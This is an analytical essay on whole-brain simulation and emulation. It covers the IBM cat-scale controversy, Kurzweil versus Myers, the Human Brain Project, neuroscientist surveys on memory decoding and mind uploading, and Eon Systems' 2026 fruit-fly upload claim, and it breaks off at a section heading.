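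Each neuron in the model was a single point that added up its inputs, fired, and adjusted its rate of firing. The team connected the neurons largely according to a statistical map from a study of cat cortex, so the wiring followed general patterns rather than the circuit of any actual cat. In one demonstration, the team fed in a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo and watched activity spread through the layers. Modha pointed out that the model was not learning the logo. He also wrote that the cat-scale simulation did not chase rats, and that neuroscience could not yet supply a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system.

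According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Modha told every journalist who interviewed him that he had made a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain. Few people kept the distinction. Berkeley Lab, IBM's partner, titled its announcement *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, which a reader could easily take to mean a complete cat cortex. Even the computational neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski wrote that Modha had announced a program that "simulated a cat brain".

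Markram ran the rival Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), which was building a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex. He sent IBM's chief technology officer a furious letter and copied it to reporters. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) quotes him calling the work a "hoax and a PR stunt" and suggesting that it did not reach the level of an ant. In the letter, he argued that the neurons were far too simple for anyone to call the result a cat's brain, and that the computing was trivial and any group with a big enough parallel machine could have done the same.

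Markram was well qualified to make the first complaint. He had helped to discover how the timing of signals strengthens or weakens a synapse, and by his account IBM's model used a crude version of that rule. He also had a motive to complain, because IBM had supplied Blue Brain's supercomputer in 2005 and relations soured when Modha started a competing project. But people outside both teams agreed with him about the biology. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (Sejnowski, 2010) compared the models and found that Modha's neurons had only a cell body and simplified spikes, while Markram's had branches, ion channels and detailed synapses.

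The comparison gave Markram only limited support, because Sejnowski added that neither model had senses or muscles, and that the activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like anything a cat does. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung went further in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book extract published by Scientific American. He argued that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and that Markram had no well-defined test of success either. Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic, but nobody had a connectome, or wiring map, of the cortex, so Markram connected them by assuming that synapses form at random wherever two branches touch. Researchers had already found exceptions to that rule. Seung had a reason to stress wiring, since his book was about connectomes, but he was right that no such map of the cortex existed.

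Markram's complaint about the computing was much weaker, and the subject was further from his own field. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other brain simulators could handle 147,000 processors. IBM's program had spread the work so evenly that the load on the processors varied by only 0.3%. Chandler's university was working for two of IBM's competitors in the same military research programme, so he had little reason to flatter IBM, although he had some reason to defend the programme. The IBM paper won the Gordon Bell Prize, but that prize rewards advances in high-performance computing, so its judges did not have to decide whether the model resembled a cat's brain.

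The number of neurons simulated could not settle the dispute, because it mostly reflected the size of the computer. Modha's team had simulated 8 million neurons in 2006 on a machine with 1 terabyte of memory. Three years later it simulated about 200 times as many on a machine with 144 times the memory. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reported that the largest runs filled essentially all of the available memory. With a bigger machine, the team would have simulated more neurons even if neuroscientists had learned nothing in the meantime. Despite the scale of these simulations, nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly's reaction to drinking sugar water in 2009.

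Modha described his team's simulation accurately, but Markram was right that it was not a cat's brain. Calling it a "hoax" was unfair, because Modha had published the model's limitations with the announcement, though the term "cat-scale" was easy to misunderstand. Modha also suggested that a near-real-time, human-scale simulation might be possible in 2019, on a machine performing 10^18 operations per second with 4 petabytes of memory. That was too optimistic about speed, since the later human-sized simulation by Lu and colleagues still ran far slower than real time.

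### Kurzweil, Myers and the size of the genome

Kurzweil, an inventor famous for predicting rapid technological change, argued in 2010 that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. He started with the human genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair holds two bits, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, which gave 25 million bytes, or around a million lines of code.

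The calculation reached the public through Gizmodo's *Reverse Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, which added that Sejnowski agreed a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a human brain. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, replied with a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Along with many insults, it made one serious objection, that the genome does not contain the brain's design. Myers wrote that the genome holds a set of molecular tools, with rules for when cells should use them. The brain then grows through billions of interactions between cells and their surroundings, most of which, he argued, nobody understands.

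He illustrated this with RHEB, a protein active in the brain. It is 184 amino acids long, and by Myers's arithmetic Kurzweil's method would describe it in about 12 bytes. But RHEB helps control how cells grow by acting on other proteins, which biologists could not have learned from the sequence. They found it out by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the rest. Anyone who wanted to derive a brain from the genome would therefore have to simulate all of development.

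Kurzweil answered that the report had misrepresented him. He had said that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. He had also cited the genome as one of several arguments against people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, not as his plan for reverse-engineering the brain. His other main argument was that the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum, which helps control skilled movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and he said the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

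The complaint was partly fair. The report Myers attacked had quoted Kurzweil as saying that the real objective was to understand how the brain operates, not necessarily to build a grand simulation. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that the date made no difference to him, though he had ended his first post with his own prediction for 2020. But the figure of a million lines of code did come from Kurzweil, and correcting the date did not improve the argument behind it.

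Information theory offers a way to test that argument. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. If a brain B grows from a genome G in surroundings S, with chance events R along the way, then

K(B) ≤ K(G) + K(S) + K(R) + c

where c is the length of a program that simulates growth. Kurzweil counted only the first term. Leaving out R is defensible if the aim is to produce some normal brain, because a short random-number generator can stand in for the chance events. Kurzweil had said something similar in an earlier essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he described genes as specifying processes that begin randomly and then organise themselves. Leaving out S is harder to defend, since it includes the egg, the womb and, for an adult, everything the person has learned. And c includes the chemistry that Myers was complaining about.

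Myers overstated his side too. He wrote that nobody can measure the information in a seed and then claim an upper limit on the complexity of what grows from it. But that measurement does set a limit when a process takes in nothing from outside. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi, and however disorderly the digits look, those lines describe them completely. Myers is right about processes that take in information along the way, which was the case he had in mind. His example was a computer chip, whose design does not contain the games and word processors that people later install on it.

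Kurzweil's number may therefore be a reasonable guess at the size of one part of the recipe for a newborn's brain. But it is very little use for predicting how long researchers would need to work the recipe out, because short programs can be extremely hard to discover from their results. It also doesn't help anyone copy a particular brain. In the Edge essay, Kurzweil himself estimated that the brain's wiring alone contains a million times more information than the genome. If he meant the compressed genome, which he then put at 23 million bytes, the wiring would take about 23 trillion bytes.

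Myers's other objection was that "exponential" progress means nothing without a starting point. Kurzweil had not said how much of the brain scientists already understood, how much remained, or how anyone would measure the difference. Myers compared this with putting a penny in the bank and expecting compound interest to make him a millionaire in twenty years. The criticism still holds, because it is not clear what evidence would show whether researchers had understood the brain's "basic principles" by 2030, when the two decades are up. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) rejected the genome estimate but took a middle position on forecasting. It accepted that technology tends to accelerate overall, and doubted that this allows anyone to predict progress on a single technology, let alone on a problem that gets more complicated as people learn more about it.

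Myers's own prediction was much easier to check. He said that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. He was right, but that same year AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, began to accurately predict the folded shapes of many proteins from their sequences, a problem Myers had mentioned as unsolved. A protein's shape does not reveal everything it does in a living cell, but people from computing had quickly advanced a field that Myers had described as stuck.

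Their qualifications explain a good deal of this. Myers was an insider on whether the genome contains a design for the brain, and he was most convincing on that question. He was no more expert than Kurzweil on information theory. Kurzweil was an outsider, but Sejnowski, who knew far more computational neuroscience than either of them, reportedly agreed with his estimate that a million lines may be enough. Agreeing with that estimate doesn't require accepting that the genome proves it.

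### The promise of a human brain in ten years

In July 2009, four months before his letter to IBM, Markram told a TED audience that scientists could simulate the human brain on a supercomputer within ten years. The model would have 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and in ten years his team would send a hologram to talk to the audience. He also suggested that the model might be conscious.

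Markram was an established neuroscientist. In 1994, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, he became the first scientist to record the electrical signals between two living neurons with a pipette attached to each. But by early 2012 his Blue Brain team had simulated only about 100 columns of rat cortex, each with roughly 10,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86,000 times as many neurons as those columns combined. Markram had also estimated that simulating a whole human brain would take 10^18 operations per second, and he expected such computers to be available by the 2020s, which left almost no room for delay in a promise due in 2019.

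Markram worked from the bottom up. According to Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, he began with ion channels, the molecules that determine when a neuron fires, and wanted everything to work at one level before he moved to the next. Where measurements were missing, his team made educated guesses and planned to replace them as other laboratories published results. Markram argued that if modellers leave out biological detail from the start, they can't be sure that their model's behaviour has anything to do with how a brain works. He also thought somebody needed to combine the findings of neuroscience, which produced 60,000 papers a year on separate parts of the brain.

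Other neuroscientists objected to Markram in person at a Swiss Academy of Sciences meeting in Bern in January 2012. Many of them used simpler models to study abilities such as pattern recognition, and they thought a model with every detail might be as hard to understand as the brain itself. Kevan Martin, co-director of an institute in Zurich, pointed out that Blue Brain's piece of cortex had no input from the senses and did almost nothing interesting. He couldn't imagine anyone obtaining data at that level of detail from more than a few regions of a rodent's brain in the next decade. Rodney Douglas, the other co-director, had introduced Markram to neuroscience in his laboratory in Cape Town. He asked what would happen if a visionary was "passionately wrong", and wanted many people to try many different ideas.

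Some expert opinion favoured Markram. In 2011 the board that oversees Switzerland's federal institutes of technology strongly endorsed Blue Brain after a review by a four-member panel. Two of the panel's members were outspoken sceptics, which makes the endorsement better evidence than praise from allies would have been. But the panel was reviewing an existing project on rat cortex, and it could approve that without believing that a human brain could be simulated by 2019.

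### Who chose the Human Brain Project

The European Commission was looking for two "flagship" research projects to fund for ten years at about €1 billion each. Markram had sat on the 27-member advisory group that endorsed the scheme, and then applied for the funding himself. His Human Brain Project won in January 2013, together with a project on graphene.

A jury of 25 experts made the choice, and the Commission kept their names secret even afterwards. At least one was a neuroscientist, but most came from other fields and were not experts on the most important question, whether the project was scientifically feasible. The funders also had economic and political aims. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, told Scientific American that politicians wanted European industry to catch up, and that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". Ebell said applicants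 made their promises more exciting at each meeting until everyone, including the scientists, was repeating them.

Part of the €1 billion was not guaranteed. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, explained that about €430 million of Commission money would go to the core team. Most of the rest depended on scientists across Europe raising money from their governments and other sources, then applying to join on terms set by the project's managers.

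### The revolt of 2014

The project started in October 2013. By the following spring its board planned to sharply reduce experimental neuroscience, drop research on non-human primates, and dissolve the cognitive neuroscience programme, which studied abilities such as memory and perception. The programme's 18 principal investigators resigned, including its director. On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, with 154 signatures, attacking the project's science and management. More than 800 people eventually signed it. The signatories threatened to boycott the part of the project that depended on outside funding.

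Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent were senior neuroscientists who had joined the Human Brain Project, and Laurent had signed the letter. They accepted simulation as a method but argued that it is useful only when data constrain it and it tests a definite hypothesis. In their view, the project had neither a detailed connectome to guide its models nor any biological hypotheses for them to test. Without experiments to correct the models, they wrote, building a huge database to feed them was at best a waste of time and money.

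The project's defenders replied that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project, which succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical problems. Anyone can tell when a genome is finished, but nobody had said what would count as a finished simulation of a human brain. Seung had the same complaint about Blue Brain. Richard Frackowiak, one of the project's directors, called the project "a CERN for the brain", after the European particle-physics laboratory. That comparison fails for much the same reason, because physicists use CERN to test hypotheses they have stated in advance.

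Many of the critics had something to lose. Those 18 investigators were losing their programme, and neuroscientists who had never joined feared that the project would take money from their own research. Frégnac and Laurent acknowledged this fear and wrote that laboratories which had lent the project credibility felt used. Martin had already said in 2012 that the argument would be a storm in the professors' teacups if so much money were not involved.

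The timing partly rebuts this suspicion. Neuroscientists had raised the main technical objections in Bern more than two years before the cuts, so the loss of the cognitive programme can't have prompted those objections. But people had worried about funding since the project began, and that may explain how loudly they objected. By Goldman's test of independence, the 800 signatures deserve less weight than 800 separate judgements.

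### What the mediators found

When the boycott threatened the project, Markram started a mediation process. A committee of 27 scientists heard both sides, and in 2015 all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. In their report, they accused the project of raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and so losing scientific credibility. They also described serious conflicts of interest. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board that distributed money among 112 institutions, and board members' own projects benefited from its decisions. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards and reported to them.

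This is stronger evidence than the open letter, because the committee examined the arguments of both sides. One of its members, Peter Dayan, directed the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, which Frégnac and Laurent had listed among the institutes largely hostile to the project, so a sceptical reader could discount the committee's opinion on the science. The findings about governance depend less on the committee's impartiality, because anyone with the membership lists could check who sat on which board. The Commission's own reviewers were much less explicit about governance, but they also required changes.

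In their dispute with Markram, Dayan and some of the letter's organisers rejected the promise of a simulated brain but still supported the project's work on computing tools, shared data and mathematical models. The project removed Markram from its executive leadership, restored cognitive neuroscience, and required every group, including his, to reapply for funding every two years.

### How it ended

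Ten years after the TED talk, there was no simulated human brain and no hologram. On the anniversary, Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* concluded that Markram "did not succeed", but conceded that science is full of failed predictions and that singling one out can look churlish. Singling this one out is fair because the promise had a deadline and helped attract a great deal of public money.

The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It left behind EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find brain atlases, data and simulation software, and it supported computers in Manchester and Heidelberg whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. These are useful and close to what the project's critics had been willing to support in 2015, but they are not what Markram had promised in 2009. Blue Brain did publish a long peer-reviewed account of its simulation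 of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex in October 2015, which dealt with the complaint that Markram had never properly published the work.

The critics were right to doubt Markram's timeline, and most of them were also right about how the project was run. The scientific argument over his method remains open, because nobody has built a human brain model from the bottom up to see whether it explains anything. The project never got far enough to test some critics' prediction that even a successful simulation would reveal little about thought or emotion, just as copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would reveal little about its software.

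Markram relied on the same knowledge of neurons and synapses in both of his 2009 interventions. It helped him in November because he was judging an existing model in his own field, and others could compare the model's neurons with real ones. In July he was predicting what thousands of other people would measure, build and pay for over ten years. He had no practice at making such predictions, and he was also asking for the money. Martin's more cautious forecast was about how quickly experimenters could collect a particular kind of data, which was much closer to his daily work.

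### What the Fugaku simulation adds

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Japan. It has almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), where some of the team work. Unlike IBM's neurons, which were modelled as single points, these have branches divided into many compartments. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model tracks ion flows and voltages inside the compartments while the cortex is at rest.

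| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of model neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2006 | 8 million | about 50 billion | Single points |
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | Single points |
| Blue Brain, by early 2012 | about 1 million | not stated | Many compartments, with ion channels |
| Fugaku, 2025 | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Many compartments, with ion channels |

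The 2025 model has hardly more neurons than the one Modha's team ran in 2006, and about half as many synapses. IBM described its 8 million neurons as 40% of a mouse-scale cortex, while the Fugaku team describes the 2025 model, with fewer than 10 million, as a whole mouse cortex. The 2025 model's advance is that it simulates each neuron in more detail, which is what Markram said IBM had left out.

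The simulation therefore supports Markram on one point. Detailed, bottom-up models can grow from a few columns to an entire cortex, and he was right to expect that computers would become powerful enough. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that simulating a brain the size of a monkey's now seems technically feasible. But he also said that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and that making it biologically realistic would require much more experimental data. Arkhipov had every reason to be proud of the result, yet his caution is close to what Martin had said in 2012.

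The university was less careful than Arkhipov. Its announcement called the model a "virtual copy" of a mouse cortex that simulates both form and function, and looked forward to using it to watch damage spread in diseases such as Alzheimer's. But the model simulates a cortex at rest, and no one has yet shown that it can do what a mouse's cortex does when the mouse is looking for food. Such a model can't be used to test Markram's claim that enough detail would eventually produce behaviour until someone connects it to senses and a body and compares the results with a living animal.

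## What do neuroscientists think about emulating a brain, and does specialist knowledge change their answer?

Two surveys give a better picture of what neuroscientists think about emulating a brain than the earlier open letter against the Human Brain Project, which mainly showed the views of several hundred critics of one project. In one survey, neuroscientists estimated how likely emulation is and when it might happen. In the other, they described their beliefs about the mind.

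### Who answered, and who asked

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They reached 273 specialists by email, chosen because they had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 replied (12.1%). They also wrote to 3,830 people listed in the booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied (7.3%). They paid specialists $75 and conference attendees $20 for finishing the survey, but only 25 specialists and 205 attendees finished it.

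With response rates this low, the results may reflect a selection effect, meaning that those who answered differ from those who didn't. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain emulation had no particular reason to open it. But sceptics could still have dropped out when the questions turned to preserved brains. People who dropped out after the opening questions did not differ significantly from the others in age, education or number of publications, but this doesn't show whether their opinions differed.

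The researchers had a stake in the answers. In the preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclosed that Kendziorra runs and partly owns Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people after legal death in the hope that someone can later revive them. McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, a non-profit. CryoDAO, a research association with Kendziorra on its board, funded the study. The third author, Zeleznikow-Johnston, had published a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. These ties could not change the respondents' answers, and the team published both the questions and the answers, but the ties may have affected which questions the team asked. In particular, the team asked about preservation that had worked perfectly, so the results are little evidence of how well it works on a dying patient.

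### Probabilities and dates

The researchers defined an emulation much as Sandberg and Bostrom had, without mentioning consciousness. Respondents imagined an animal's brain after aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which technicians fix the tissue with chemicals and then store it at a very low temperature. The procedure keeps the connections between neurons in place but stops all activity.

| What someone could do, in theory, with the preserved brain | Median probability |
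|---|---|
| Decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| Make an emulation that reproduces the animal's memory behaviour, with activity recordings only from other animals of its species | 40% |
| Make the same emulation, with recordings from that animal's own brain cells too | 62% |

The first two medians are oddly close, because copying a whole brain should take much more information than reading a few memories from it. The recordings from other animals may explain part of this. Many respondents may also have had one general opinion about preserved brains and given it twice. Those who gave higher answers to one question did tend to give higher answers to the other, with a rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean that respondents were in exactly the same order on both questions).

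Adding recordings from the animal itself raised the median by 22 points. This suggests that many respondents shared Zanichelli and colleagues' doubts about inferring function from structure alone.

Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of three species. These are the medians:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
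|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is only approximate, because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Still, at least half were less than 10% confident that a human brain would be emulated before 2075. That is far more cautious than Markram's ten years, and more cautious than the Allen Institute's "few decades". But only about one in ten gave it less than a 10% chance of ever happening. As with Markram, the respondents' dates deserve less weight than their judgements about synapses.

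### Two camps

The median answer for decoding memories was 41%, but the answers had two peaks, one near 10% and another near 75%. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues saw the peaks by eye and then checked them with Hartigans' dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak. If there were really only one peak, a result this extreme would turn up about 1% of the time. Many of the neuroscientists thought decoding would probably work, and many thought it almost certainly wouldn't. Someone who saw only the median would probably think the field was mildly doubtful.

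Respondents disagreed less about where memories are stored. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. But only 46% agreed that anyone could, even in theory, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included every biomolecule, and 32% disagreed. So at least about a quarter of respondents attributed memories mainly to these lasting changes but did not agree that a memory could be read from such a snapshot.

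This is less contradictory than it sounds. When respondents were asked what else might be needed to read a memory, 47% picked recordings of the brain's changing activity from a list, and 43% picked information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Some of them may believe that a memory exists only while neurons are active, in which case preserving the brain would destroy the memory. There is good evidence against this, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients recover with their memories. Others may believe that the memory is in the structure but that nobody could interpret it without first observing the circuit's activity.

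In their survey of neuroscientists, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare a preserved brain to a hard drive with the power off. Engineers can recover data from such a drive because they know how it stores the data, but neuroscientists don't know how the brain stores information. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also point out that geneticists know which three-letter sequences of DNA specify which parts of a protein, while memory researchers have not agreed on what the equivalent is, or whether there is one. Most respondents thought that reading memories from a brain would require information about structures about 500 nanometres across, but not the atomic details of biomolecules. They disagreed about the scales in between. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, suggests that researchers who disagree about how the brain stores information may be defining their terms differently,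 so part of the dispute may be about words.

### Do specialists answer differently?

Respondents rated their own expertise in three subjects, and none of the ratings predicted their answers to the decoding question well. If knowing about memory helped people answer that question, specialists' estimates should differ from everyone else's.

| Self-rated expertise | Rank correlation with the decoding estimate | p-value |
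|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience of memory storage | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| Brain preservation techniques | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Neural modelling, simulation or emulation | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Whether respondents worked in a laboratory, on theory or on both also made no clear difference, and neither did having a PhD. Age predicted the estimates better than any kind of expertise did, and older respondents were less hopeful (−0.23).

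The engram researchers gave lower estimates than the conference attendees, with a median of 30% against 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). If the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten, and the usual threshold for significance is one in twenty.

A non-significant result does not show that the groups agree, especially with so few specialists. If engram researchers as a whole were split evenly between optimists and pessimists, a random sample of 25 would still divide 15 to 10, or more unevenly, about 42% of the time. When opinions cluster around 10% and 75%, a few extra people on one side can move the median a long way. The specialists may be considerably more doubtful than other neuroscientists, or they may not differ at all. The sample can rule out only more extreme possibilities, such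 as that almost every engram researcher considers decoding hopeless.

The correlations are better evidence because they use the whole sample. With more than 200 people and a correlation of −0.08, the true figure is unlikely to be much stronger than −0.2, so memory expertise probably has at most a modest effect on the estimates. But respondents may have misjudged their own expertise. They also all had at least some connection with neuroscience, so the survey compares people who know a lot about brains with people who know even more about one aspect of them, and doesn't show whether a neuroscientist's estimate is better than a layperson's.

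Expertise was related to the answers in one case. Respondents who rated their knowledge of memory storage more highly gave lower probabilities that anyone could make an emulation without recordings from the living animal, though Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues call this correlation small. It is consistent with the engram researchers' lower median, and it makes sense that people who study how brains store memories would be more aware of what cannot be learned from a dead brain.

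Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable judgement help explain why expertise made so little difference. Nobody has ever decoded a long-term memory from a preserved brain, so nobody has learned from getting the answer wrong. The engram researchers know more of the relevant evidence, which makes them experts in Goldman's weaker sense, but that evidence does not yet settle the question. Some respondents commented that the answer could "go either way" or that their own was "wild speculation".

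Neuroscientists were also poor judges of what their colleagues thought. When respondents guessed what other neuroscientists would say about decoding memories, their guesses closely followed their own answers (0.76). So a neuroscientist who tells a journalist that "most people in the field" consider emulation possible, or absurd, may be describing only their own opinion.

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), a later survey by the same team, asked 334 US physicians a similar question: how likely was it that a perfectly preserved brain would keep enough information about memory and personality to make revival possible one day? The median estimate was 25.5%. Medians for individual specialties were all between about 20% and 30%, though each specialty had too few respondents for a careful comparison.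 Physicians who said they knew more about preservation tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of 0.26). What they learned may have persuaded them, or they may have read about preservation because they already found it plausible. A one-time survey can't show which explanation is right, and the same problem affects any claim that the people who know most about emulation believe in it most.

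### What neuroscientists believe about the mind

The survey on memory asked respondents to set philosophical questions aside, but Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) asked about them directly in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*. They collected 280,225 email addresses from neuroscience papers of the previous ten years and sent the survey out in April and May 2025. About 1.4% of the people they reached responded, and 2,657 answered enough questions to be counted. The sample is large, but that doesn't correct for who chose to reply, and the researchers acknowledge that a survey about the mind–brain problem probably attracted people already interested in it. The Spanish broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *¿Podremos leer la mente?* that one researcher in five believes people will be able to transfer a mind's activity to a computer, but did not mention the low response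 rate.

Respondents rated five statements about mind and brain without seeing the philosophical labels.

| Position | What the statement claimed | Agreed, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive physicalism | All mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain | 64% |
| Nonreductive physicalism | A human being is one reality, but mental activity is not entirely reducible to the nervous system | 43% |
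| Dual-aspect monism | A human being is a unity with two distinct but inseparable dimensions, mental and biological | 41% |
| Dualism | Body and mind are two realities that somehow interact | 37% |
| Functionalism | A human being is a set of functions that different physical materials could carry out | 35% |

Respondents could agree with as many statements as they liked, and the percentages add up to well over 200. At least 6% must have agreed both that mental activity is entirely reducible to the brain and that it isn't. These are quick reactions to difficult statements, so a difference of a few points means little.

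About 22% agreed that advances in neuroscience "will achieve" mental uploading, the transfer of a person's mental activity to a synthetic device. This share of respondents can't be directly compared with the 62% in the survey on memory, which is a median probability, although Navarro-Peña and colleagues describe the 22% as more conservative. If every neuroscientist thought uploading had a 40% chance, the median would be 40%, but none of them should agree that it will happen. The questions also differed, since the one on memory was about what is possible in theory with good recordings and the one on uploading was about what neuroscience will do.

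Opinion was divided on computational theory, which explains brain function as a kind of computation. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated it 5.4 on average as a framework, and 44% said it was useful in their own research. Opinions on this question did vary by field, with cognitive and computational neuroscientists more favourable than molecular and cellular, translational and clinical neuroscientists. Their work may have shaped their views, but people who doubt that brains compute are also unlikely to choose a career in computational neuroscience. Choosing a computational neuroscientist to judge brain emulation therefore makes a favourable answer more likely.

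For most comparisons between fields, the researchers combined related answers into scores. The score that included uploading mainly measured optimism about neuroscience and belief that the mind is reducible to the brain. Molecular and cellular neuroscientists scored higher on it, and clinical neuroscientists and people with a background in the social sciences or humanities scored lower. But the molecular and cellular neuroscientists were less convinced that the brain is a kind of computer.

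The score that included functionalism did not differ significantly by academic background or research area, but men scored higher than women, liberals higher than conservatives, and atheists higher than Catholics, Protestants and agnostics. We would expect this pattern if people's views on functionalism don't come from laboratory work. But the evidence is weak, because the score also included two questions about determinism and free will, which counted for more than functionalism did.

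### The part that neuroscience does not settle

Reductive physicalism drew 64% support and functionalism 35%, so at least 29% of respondents accepted that the mind is reducible to the brain without accepting that other materials could do the same job. These views are consistent, since a person can likewise believe that digestion is nothing more than what the gut does and still deny that a computer model of a gut digests anything. Learning that the brain produces the mind therefore does not commit anyone to believing that a computer could produce one. The survey may understate support for functionalism, because its statement was about "the human being" rather than the mind, and a functionalist about minds may think there is more to a human being than a mind.

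Whether an emulation would behave like the original brain also depends on a philosophical premise that experiments could test. If dualism is true and a non-physical mind helps control the body, a perfect copy of the brain's causal structure would leave out one of the causes of behavior, so the copy might behave differently. If researchers emulated an animal's brain and the emulation behaved just as the animal had, that would be strong evidence against this kind of dualism.

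It is much harder to think of an experiment that could show whether the emulation has a mind. Suppose a neuroscientist suspects that consciousness depends on some chemical property of living neurons. She could replace a patient's neurons with devices that do everything else the same and ask the patient whether anything has changed. If the devices do the same job, the patient will give the same answer as before. A functionalist will conclude that the patient is still conscious, while an opponent who accepts all the same neuroscience will conclude that unconscious devices can produce the same words. In the survey, 38% agreed that neuroscience can already explain subjective experience or will be able to, but they still have to say what would count as an explanation.

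The neuroscientists' 40% was their estimate of the probability that an emulation could reproduce an animal's memory behaviour. In their paper on physicians, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues described it as the probability that preservation would keep a brain "compatible with at least one potential revival method". But an emulation counts as revival only if the copy would be the same individual, and the survey had no question about that.

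Even specialists who are optimistic about emulation disagree about whether it would bring a person back. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, and 81% agreed with the statement about synapses that 70% of the neuroscientists had accepted. When asked whether an emulation would really bring the person back, 16 leaned towards yes, five towards no, and one was unsure.

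Philosophers do not agree on whether a person would survive being copied. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey about the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy somewhere else. About 40% of philosophers said that the traveller dies and 35% that the traveller survives. Asking the copy would not settle the question. One of the 22 practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too, while one of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to learn what it was.

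## How did specialists judge the 2026 claim that a fruit fly had been uploaded?

In the 2024 survey, the median neuroscientist estimated a 50% chance that someone would have emulated a worm, with its 302 neurons, by 2045. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. Because Eon was describing something it had built, specialists could judge the claim without forecasting, as long as they could find out what it had built.

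### The announcement

Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of Eon, first posted a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand, stops to clean itself and eats banana, while dots representing its brain flicker alongside. On 8 March the company's chief executive, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal", but listed limitations, including that the fly could not form long-term memories.

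TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, describes how the claim spread. Elon Musk replied "wow", and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called the fly a living being. Accounts that promote AI repeated the video captions as fact, and some websites asked whether humans were next. Tangermann's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* attributes the claim to a company in its text but not in its headline. The attention added no evidence, because the people praising the fly had seen only the same videos as everyone else.

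On 10 March, Eon Systems published a technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It is much more careful than the announcement and calls the fly a work in progress. But Eon released no code or data with it, so other scientists could not run the simulation themselves.

### What Eon built

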